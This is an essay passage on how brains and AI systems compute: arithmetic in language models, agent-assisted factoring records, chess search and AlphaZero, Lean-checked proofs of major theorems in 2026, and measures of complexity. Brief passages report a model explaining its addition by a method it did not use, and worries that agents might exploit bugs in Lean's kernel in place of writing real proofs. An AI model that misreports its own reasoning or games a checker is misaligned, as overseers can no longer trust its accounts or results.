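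The figure of 10 bits per second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* gives a lower estimate of 3 to 4 bits per second for the control of attention and decisions.

The number also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the measure includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. It counts which key a person presses but not how hard, although the brain controls both. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system's neurons (reported in Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Sauerbrei told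 The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. These skills are also much harder to automate than arithmetic, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

Sauerbrei nevertheless called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include arithmetic on paper. But the rate at which information passes through a person doesn't measure how much the person calculates. The two ten-digit numbers above together contain about 66 bits, which a person could take in within seven seconds at 10 bits per second. The person spends the other nine minutes or so on intermediate steps. A processor is better at multiplication mostly because it does those steps quickly and in parallel.

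### How a language model adds

A language model runs on processors that multiply accurately, but it can't use them directly to work out a sum in its prompt. The processors calculate the activity of the network's units, and that activity has to produce the answer. The model learns a method for addition during training rather than being programmed with one.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation, worked out which internal features influenced which others, and checked the result by suppressing features in the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other uses only the last digits and has, in effect, memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the model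 outputs 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model had learned to explain addition from text that people wrote, and had separately learned to do addition. It gets the same result as a pupil by a different procedure, and its explanation can't be used to tell which procedure it used.

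These shortcuts don't extend to long numbers. Each pass through a network uses a fixed number of layers, but longer multiplications need more sequential steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues trained small networks to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. With ordinary training, the networks got almost no answers right. The middle digits of a product depend on many pairs of input digits, and the networks did not learn to store partial results and retrieve them later. A network of the same type learned the task when its training started with the written steps and gradually removed them.

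Models do much better if they can write out their working. In February 2025 Yuntian Deng tested OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, and found that it multiplied well up to about 13 digits by 13 but was less accurate with longer numbers. Later that year Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of numbers to look up and add to a running total. Large models that answered immediately failed within a few steps, while GPT-5, reasoning in text, completed more than 1,000.

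Such calculations still fail at some length because each step carries a small chance of error. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, and that errors are independent. It completes the 300 steps of the ten-digit multiplication without a mistake about 74 per cent of the time. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes about 30,000 steps, and its chance of getting them all right is practically zero. To get back to 74 per cent, the model would need an error rate per step a hundred times lower.

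Running code removes this problem. The model writes a one-line program to multiply the two numbers, and a computer runs it and returns the exact product, whether the numbers have ten digits or ten thousand. The model can still copy a digit wrongly or choose the wrong calculation, such as adding a discount instead of subtracting it. Its role resembles that of de Prony's algebraists, who decided what the clerks should add.

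### The factoring records of 2026

In September 2026, AI systems took on this organising work for some very large factoring calculations. Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no one has published a fast way for ordinary computers to reverse it, and the RSA encryption system depends on that difficulty. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of numbers to factor as a challenge, each the product of two secret primes.

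Trying one prime after another is hopeless for numbers of this size. The methods that work look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target number. To factor 1,649, for instance:

- 41² leaves the remainder 32, and 43² leaves 200. Neither is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
- 41 × 43 leaves the remainder 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder.
- The difference between those squares, (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194, is therefore a multiple of 1,649.
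- The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

The number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring large RSA numbers, is a much more elaborate version of this. A sieving stage collects a huge number of useful remainders, and a matrix stage works out which of them combine into squares. In 2020 a team used it to factor RSA-250, which has 829 binary digits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the calculation would have taken one processor core about 2,700 years, including 2,450 for sieving, and that tens of thousands of machines shared the work.

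This record stood until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of the 862-bit number RSA-260 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Reports at first disagreed about how Lu had done it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) credits Cognition's coding agent, Devin. A coding agent is a language model that can run programs, see the results and continue. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* said that Lu had seemingly used no AI, and presumed that Lu had tested random primes, which can't be right because there are more than 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits.

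Stephen Weis of Anthropic broke the record again on 19 September by factoring RSA-896, an 896-bit number. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to roughly 1,100 graphics processors running continuously. The processors would otherwise have been idle, so the work also included fitting the calculation into whatever capacity was free.

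The agents did not find a new way to factor numbers. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks these records, describes the result as "faster engineering, not a math break". It estimates that RSA-2048, a commonly used size, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 by the same method. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) likewise says that Claude's contribution was to coordinate computing capacity.

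That contribution is still a large part of the job. Rewriting the software for different hardware and dividing the work among machines used to need specialists such as Comrie, who did this for the *Almanac*. People chose the target and supervised, and the amount of supervision an agent needs varies. *quadratic sieve*, a mathematician's account of writing a simpler factoring program with OpenAI's agent Codex, reports that Codex wrote code very well and caught small errors quickly. But it tended not to measure the program's performance, even when told that speed was the goal, and it once gave up on a small number because it had found only half of the remainders it needed.

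## Search among many possibilities

Search means finding a good option by generating possibilities and testing them. Factoring a large number, planning a route, choosing a chess move and looking for a proof are all searches. Long multiplication, by contrast, follows a fixed procedure.

A search problem has states, moves that lead from one state to another, and a goal. For a Rubik's cube, the states are its 2⁶⁵ or so arrangements, the moves are the 18 possible turns of a face, and the goal is the arrangement with one colour on each side. There are 18 possible first turns and 18 second turns after each of them, which makes 18 × 18 = 324 sequences of two turns. In general, with b options at each step, the number of paths d steps long is

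b × b × … × b = bᵈ

Twenty turns are enough to solve any scrambled Rubik's Cube, but there are about 10²⁵ sequences of twenty turns. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 400 million years. The rapid growth in the number of sequences as turns are added is called combinatorial explosion, and it makes trying every possibility impractical in all but the smallest problems.

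### Pruning the tree of chess moves

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Two moves by each side can unfold in about 1.5 million (35⁴) ways, and four moves by each side in more than two trillion. A game of forty moves by each side has more than 10¹²³ possible courses. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer that is 35 times as fast can look ahead only one more move by one side.

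Chess programs therefore stop at some depth and score the positions they have reached. The simplest scoring rule adds up the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks its best move. This procedure is called minimax.

Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as minimax with much less work. Suppose the program has worked out that move A leaves it one pawn ahead, even after the opponent's best reply. It now looks at move B, and the first reply it tries wins the program's queen. The opponent may have even better replies to B, but they don't matter, because B is already worse than A. The program can skip the other 34 replies and everything that follows from them.

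In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out the most that this can save. If the program always happens to try the best move first, then for an even depth d it has to score only

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

final positions instead of bᵈ. At a depth of eight, this is about three million instead of two trillion. The count falls roughly to its square root, so the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. In the worst order, pruning saves nothing. A program that always knew the best move wouldn't need to search at all, so real programs guess, for example by trying captures first. Even this exact method depends on some knowledge of chess.

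### How people choose a chess move

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players, from club members to some of the best in the world, to think aloud while they chose a move in an unfamiliar position. The grandmasters noticed good moves sooner and chose better ones, but they did not look much further ahead or consider many more options than good club players. Players at every level seemed to examine at most about a hundred positions.

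De Groot also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. William Chase and Herbert Simon tested this in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position of about 25 pieces from a real game, the master put 16 pieces back correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces rather than having better memories in general. Simon later estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these groups. The study had only three participants, but later studies also found that masters have a large advantage on real positions, along with a small one on random boards.

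De Groot's finding about depth has not held up as well, perhaps because his positions didn't call for much calculation. In 2004 Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet used harder positions and found that stronger players searched more and deeper. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023 with a game where players try to get four in a row on a small board. They fitted a search program to people's moves, adjusting how far it looked ahead and how often it missed something, until it made similar choices. When fitted to more experienced players, the program looked further ahead. This measures depth only indirectly, but the fitted program also predicted how long people took and where they looked.

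### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. In *Hostages*, an essay on the future of mathematicians, Mordecki (2026) recalls that chess then lost its aura and became "nothing more than a game".

Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million chess positions per second. At that speed, it could examine the hundred positions a person might consider in half a microsecond, and 36 billion positions in three minutes. Without pruning, it could have looked almost seven moves ahead in that time, counting both sides' moves. In practice, it looked about twelve moves ahead on average, and much further when one side had few sensible replies.

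Deep Blue's engineers also gave it a great deal of chess knowledge. Its scoring rule used about 8,000 features of a position, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Kasparov still lost by only one point, although the machine examined hundreds of millions of times as many positions as he did. His judgement of which moves to consider made up for nearly all of that difference.

### AlphaZero's tree search

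AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned this kind of judgement. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess but no advice on how to play. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which estimates how promising that move is, and a value for the whole position, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

To choose a move, AlphaZero builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps:

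1. It starts from the current position and follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds this position to the tree.
3. The network calculates the position's value and the probabilities of the moves from it.
4. It goes back along the path and updates the average value of every move on it, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

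The first step selects the move a with the highest score, where

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the probability the network gives that move. N is the number of times the search has visited the current position, and n(a) is the number of times it has tried move a from there. The number c sets how much weight exploration gets.

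Suppose that c is 1.25, that the search has visited a position 100 times, and that there are three moves:

| Move | P | Times tried | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.3 | 24 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | −0.30 | −0.12 |

The search tries B next because it has examined B much less than A, even though A has the better average. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A. The search rarely tries C unless A and B start to look bad. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move that it has tried most often.

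The search also provides the training data. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, usually repeating the four steps 800 times for each move. The training program adjusted the network so that its probabilities came closer to how often the search had tried each move, and its values came closer to the results of the games. A better network made the search better, which gave the network better examples.

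After nine hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and AlphaZero only about 60,000.

A rough calculation shows why that was enough. With 60,000 positions, a program that considers all 35 moves in every position can look only about three moves ahead. If it considers just the three most promising moves each time, it can look ten moves ahead, since 3¹⁰ is 59,049. AlphaZero's probabilities narrowed the search in about this way, though less strictly, and its values let it judge a position without playing out the moves that followed.

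### Trading knowledge for search

AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, but this did not save computation. Its network needs roughly three billion arithmetic operations to judge one position, while Stockfish's hand-written formula at the time needed a tiny fraction of that. AlphaZero's success means the extra computation was better used to judge each position well than to examine more positions.

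Andy Jones measured this trade-off in 2021 by training many small versions of AlphaZero to play the board game Hex. A program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much computation during play to reach the same strength.

Neither search nor learned evaluation has made the other unnecessary. The network of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, was about 2,100 rating points weaker without search, a gap at which the weaker side would almost never win. In 2024 DeepMind trained a network that played fast online chess at grandmaster level without any search, but it had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored through billions of searches.

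### How language models search

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from roughly 100,000 options. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far more than there are possible games of chess. Training makes nearly all of these texts extremely unlikely, which narrows the search much as AlphaZero's move probabilities do.

A model can search within a single piece of reasoning. It tries an approach, finds a contradiction, then goes back and tries something else. Developers encourage this with reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, because attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes are rewarded more often.

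It can also make many separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent after 100 independent attempts and more than 99 per cent after 500. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts on real programming problems. One model solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250.

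The formula has two weaknesses. Attempts by the same model are not really independent, since they tend to fail for the same reasons. If a problem needs an idea the model never produces, p is zero and extra attempts don't help.

Someone must also pick out the successful attempt. Brown and colleagues could run tests on each program, but for tasks without an automatic check they had to choose by majority vote or a similar method, and the benefit of more attempts levelled off. A vote fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong. Most work outside programming and mathematics has no quick and reliable check, which is one reason AI systems do less well at it.

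### Why proof checkers help

Mathematics has an almost ideal way to check proofs. In the programming language Lean, people or AI systems can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to verify them. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof. Persuasive writing can't make the kernel accept a false step, though it might sway a tired human referee.

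A tiny error rate per step ruins long calculations by language models. The kernel removes this problem by checking each step. If it rejects one, the model can try again until a step passes, so later steps don't depend on the mistake. A large proof can also be split into smaller statements, called lemmas, which many agents can work on at the same time.

In August 2026, for example, Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. They worked in parallel for eleven days, writing intermediate statements, checking each other's statements and proving them. According to Anthropic, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. This shows how far checked search can go when the main ideas are available, since the agents were translating a theorem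 that people had already proved.

A search that rewards anything the checker accepts might also find a bug in the checker. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. Breitner reports that people began to worry that agents would exploit these bugs instead of writing real proofs, though he had not seen an agent do so unless someone had asked it to. People responded by running many independent checkers and writing new ones that are mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

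No checker can determine whether the theorem is the one people care about, or whether the proof contains a new idea. Three mathematical results from 2026 differ a great deal in how new the ideas in their proofs are.

### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is, roughly, the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for its rational points, where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. The curve y² = x³ − 2 contains the rational point (3, 5), because 27 − 2 = 25. The line that just touches the curve there meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), another rational point. Drawing more lines through known points and reflecting the results gives infinitely many others.

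Every rational point on this curve comes from (3, 5) in this way, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. Epoch AI then included finding one of rank at least 30 in a collection of unsolved problems for AI systems. *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* asks for a curve and 30 independent points on it, which a computer can check easily, and expresses the hope that an AI system would solve the problem through "a useful new idea".

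A curve of rank at least 30 appeared on a public leaderboard on 20 August 2026, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. The credit went to an internal version of Claude, together with Ava Howell and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge. According to Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, Howell and Alpöge used a relatively simple prompt, though both knew the field well. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon that Elkies, Klagsbrun and the amateur number theorist Samuel Li had reached rank at least 32 by 17 October.

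The race produced no new idea, and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, presents it as a sign of AI's current limits. All the record curves came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which is to slice a particular surface in the right way and look for high-rank curves among the slices. The mathematician Andrej Dujella told the magazine that AI is now "a real participant in the search", but that a person constructed the geometric object that makes the records possible.

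The equation of the October curve has coefficients of 71 and 106 digits, and there are about 10¹⁷⁷ pairs of numbers of that size. Li estimates that searchers have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, and they have found three of rank at least 32. Picking coefficients at random would have been hopeless. Elkies's technique directed the search toward promising curves, much as AlphaZero's probabilities direct its search toward promising chess moves, but a mathematician had to devise the technique.

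Li has made some progress beyond faster searching by finding several other surfaces that work about as well as the original. But nobody has a method that produces ever higher ranks. Lewis Combes, who helped to find one of the three curves, told Quanta Magazine that he had half expected someone to announce new records every week after August to advertise an unpublished method. That did not happen, and Combes sees no hint that any person or machine has such a method. Epoch AI intended its problem to require a new idea, but a large search using an old idea was enough to solve it.

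### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first theory of this type in 1954 (*Yang-Mills Exists*, physics blog 4gravitons, 2026), and physicists now use one to describe the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Their approximate calculations agree with experiments, but nobody had proved that a well-defined mathematical theory lies behind the approximations in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The proof covers the "pure" theory, which describes the carriers of the force without the matter they act on. Whether the theory's lightest particle must have a mass above zero remains an open question.

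Five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the work. Lean could settle whether the proof was valid, so the reviewers concentrated on whether the theorem was the one OpenAI had announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal statement was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

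This episode shows that even with a proof checker, people still have to decide what a formal statement must include. A search finds whatever meets the stated goal, so if someone states the goal slightly too loosely, the search can find a valid proof that falls short of what everyone wanted. In this case, the decision took experts in both physics and mathematics.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. People had therefore done much of the underlying work, as in the elliptic curve race. But a proof that builds on earlier work can still contain major new ideas. The committee's statements cover correctness and credit, not how the model found its argument, so they are weak evidence either way about how much of the argument was new.

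### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, while a standard formula predicts about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't be more than about 550, and this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line, called the critical line.

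Claude first made progress on a neighbouring problem. In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff set it to work on the full hypothesis, and it produced a partial result about the zeros instead. Anthropic published one agent's transcript as *How the one-half result was found* (2026). Another Claude agent had told this one to develop an idea for limiting how many zeros could lie off the line. It found that the idea did not work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions had not suggested. The process took three and a half hours and 53 uses of software tools. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

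On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) writes that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. There was no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The Yang–Mills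 review took weeks because that problem had no such agreed statement.

Alpöge describes how the work was divided in an account that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem about equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts as m zeros, there are at most D/m solutions.

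Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge writes that he had been trying to combine two ideas from a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right place to apply them. This led to a substitute for the repeated zero, built from a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using about √X links for a sum over numbers up to X, so that the chain grows with the problem. Alpöge writes that this was one of tens of such suggestions, and that "Claude far outpaced me" near the end.

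If this account is right, Claude contributed ideas as well as searching through existing ones. The account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude, but he also has reason to claim the ideas for himself and credits many of them to Claude. The proof still depended on an expert's sense of direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta Magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

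Eleven days before the proof appeared, Mordecki wrote that AI did not yet seem able to come up with new theories or essentially new problems, though it probably would in time. The proof does not clearly contradict that view. It answers a question that a person asked in 1859 and, according to a number theorist whom Torres cites, draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. But it may also contain a new theory that nobody has yet extracted from the code. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument greatly, perhaps very soon, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

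## What "more complex" can mean

The Riemann proof's 17 million lines are a poor guide to the complexity of its argument, because mathematicians may shorten the proof greatly. The same problem arises with brains. Someone who calls the brain more complex than any algorithm may mean that it has more parts, that it takes longer to describe, that its behaviour is harder to learn from examples, or that no algorithm could ever do what it does. The first two claims concern the structural gap, and researchers can estimate both. The last two concern whether a machine could match people at all, and their supporters rely on mathematical theorems.

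### The number of parts

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who in 2009 dissolved the brains of four men into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that belonged to neurons and counted them in small samples. About 69 billion of the neurons were in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps to coordinate movement, and only about 16 billion were in the cortex.

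Estimates of the number of synapses are much rougher. Mordecki gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Stone assumes 7,000 synapses for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or about 600 trillion in total. That is probably too high, because 7,000 is typical of the cortex, while most neurons in the cerebellum take input from only about four fibres. At that rate, the cortex alone would have about 110 trillion synapses, close to the 100 trillion that Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* gives for the whole brain.

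Mordecki puts the largest artificial networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters. Mordecki's ranges imply that a brain has 100 to 10,000 times as many synapses as these networks have parameters. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025 that anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters. Stone writes that the brain has about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4, which would give GPT-4 two trillion parameters.

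Most of an AI model's parameters are strengths of connections, so the fair comparison is with the brain's synapses rather than its neurons. People sometimes compare a model's trillion parameters with the brain's 86 billion neurons instead, and conclude that AI overtook the brain years ago.

Even the comparison with synapses is loose, because a computer can use one parameter in many places. LeNet-5, a convolutional network that read handwritten digits in the 1990s, had about 341,000 connections but only 60,000 parameters. A language model likewise uses the same parameters for every token it reads. A synapse stays in one place, so a brain needs separate synapses to detect edges in each part of the field of view. The brain's synapse count therefore includes many near-copies that an engineer would store only once. But a real neuron does more than an artificial unit, so counting connections leaves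 out some of the brain's complexity.

The number of parts is also a poor guide to ability. Stone cites a 2024 experiment in which Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a puzzle box. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push one tab aside for no reward, then push a second. No bee worked this out alone, but some learned it from a trained bee. Stone says a bee has about 100,000 neurons. Most counts for honeybees are closer to a million, but a human brain still has about 86,000 times as many.

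Larger brains do not always do more. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all of them are in its cerebellum. Larger AI models do not always do more either. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, answered 44 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Four years later, Meta's Llama 3 scored 67 per cent with 8 billion parameters, mainly because Meta had trained it on far more text.

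### The length of the description

Description length is a better measure of intricacy because it ignores repetition. A million zeros and a record of a million coin flips have the same number of digits, but a one-line program can print the zeros, while the coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the record itself. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently turned this idea into a definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is

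K(x) = the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints x and then stops

The first million digits of π look random, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can calculate them. The choice of programming language matters little for long strings. A translator can convert programs from one language to another, so changing the language alters the complexity by at most the translator's length, which is the same for every string.

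Finding an upper limit for K(x) is easy, because the length of any program that prints x is one. For example, we can add the size of a zip file of x to the length of the program that unpacks it. But there is no general way to confirm that a program is the shortest that prints x. We could try running every shorter program, but some never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that there is no general method for identifying which ones.

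A short argument shows that no other method can work either. Suppose a program one million bits long could calculate K for any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, calculate K for each, and print the first one with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program is a description of the string and is only a little over a million bits long, so the string's complexity can't be much above a million bits, which is a contradiction.

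Figures for the description length of a brain or a model are therefore upper limits, which a better description might reduce. Nobody can prove that the brain's shortest description is longer than a model's, so researchers can only compare the best descriptions they have.

#### Starting recipes

A brain and an AI system each have a starting recipe and a learned state. The recipe is the genome for a brain and the training code for an AI system. The learned state is the synapses of a particular adult or the trained parameters of a model. Comparing the genome with a model's parameters, or the training code with an adult brain, would confuse a recipe with a learned state.

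The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four chemical bases, which takes two bits to record, so the genome needs at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Epoch AI gives 400 megabytes, which is too low unless the letters are compressed. It also says that a person's genome can be compressed to about 4 megabytes, because people's DNA is nearly identical. But reconstructing the genome from those 4 megabytes requires another human genome as a reference.

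Training code can be much shorter. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which can train a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2, has about 600 lines, or a few dozen kilobytes. It relies on large software libraries, and the leading companies' code is certainly longer, but the essential steps fit on a few pages.

By this measure, the brain's recipe is longer. But the genome also contains instructions for the rest of the body, along with long stretches that seem to do nothing. It describes how to build neurons, while training code leaves out the design of the chips it runs on. Neither recipe includes the examples the system learns from.

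#### Learned states

To describe an adult brain, we need the strength of every synapse. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues used reconstructions of tiny pieces of rat brain to estimate how precisely a synapse can store its strength. Sometimes one neuron makes two synapses on the same branch of another, so both have had the same history of signals. These pairs were almost the same size. From the small differences, the team calculated that synapses have about 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse.

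If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, 10¹⁴ synapses hold about 59 terabytes. Epoch AI assumes 8 bits per synapse and gets 100 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, so storing the brain's synaptic strengths would take 30 to 50 times as much space.

The difference grows when wiring is included. Most artificial networks are wired in a regular pattern, such as every unit in one layer connecting to every unit in the next, which a few lines of code can describe. The brain's wiring is irregular. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a simple list of where each synapse leads would need several hundred terabytes, far more than the synapses' strengths would. The list could be made shorter because most connections are local, but nobody knows by how much.

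#### Whether the genome could specify the synapses

Epoch AI argues that people must learn most of what their synapses contain. The genome holds at most 750 megabytes, while the strengths of the synapses take up at least 59 terabytes, nearly 80,000 times as much, so the genome can't contain a list of them. Epoch AI concludes that the genome can specify only general features, such as the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts.

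The genome can't contain a plain list of synaptic strengths. But that doesn't show that learning sets them, because a short program can produce a large and intricate result. AlphaZero's network had tens of millions of parameters, all of which came from the rules of the game, a training program and random numbers, which a short formula can generate. Anyone who ran the same program identically would get the same parameters. Their Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small, although producing them took thousands of processors. The genome might likewise contain compact growth rules that produce detailed wiring.

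This seems to happen in fruit flies. Identifying one neuron in a fly's brain takes about 17 bits, so a list of where the brain's 50 million synapses lead would take about 107 megabytes. The fly's genome has about 180 million letters, or 45 megabytes, which is too small to hold the list. Yet a male fly that grows up alone can walk, fly and court a female almost normally, so rules of growth must produce most of the useful wiring.

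Anthony Zador drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same mismatch in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argued that animals are born with so many abilities that most of their behaviour can't come from learning, and that the small genome forces evolution to find compact, general wiring rules. Both readings fit the arithmetic, which limits only how many independent details the genome can set. Researchers have to study behaviour and development to find out how much people learn.

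#### The problem of noise

Some of the brain's wiring is probably accidental. In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues compared the wiring of eight genetically identical roundworms and found many connections present in some worms but not others. Such differences make a brain's description longer, whether or not they do anything useful.

Random noise has the longest description. A 100-terabyte disk filled with coin-flip results would almost certainly have a Kolmogorov complexity close to 100 terabytes, more than the estimate for the strengths of the brain's synapses. But nobody would call the disk more complex than a brain in any interesting sense. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann suggested counting only the description of a thing's regularities, but someone must then decide which details are regularities and which are accidents.

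The useful information in a brain may be a small fraction of the total. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer measured how quickly people take in and forget information from reading, pictures and other material, and estimated that a person retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, over a lifetime. This is almost 500,000 times smaller than the estimate from synapses, though it is too low for everything the brain has learned because it covers what people can recall or recognise, not skills like riding a bicycle. Models also use more bits than they need, since engineers often cut each parameter from 16 bits to 4 with little loss of accuracy.

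As far as anyone can tell, the brain's learned state therefore has a longer description than any current model's. No one knows how much of that description is necessary for what people can do.

### How hard human behaviour is to learn

Complexity can also describe a problem instead of an object. A Rubik's cube is simple to describe but hard to solve. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious argument that human behaviour is too complex for AI systems to learn. It presents a proof that learning from examples to behave like a person is "intractable".

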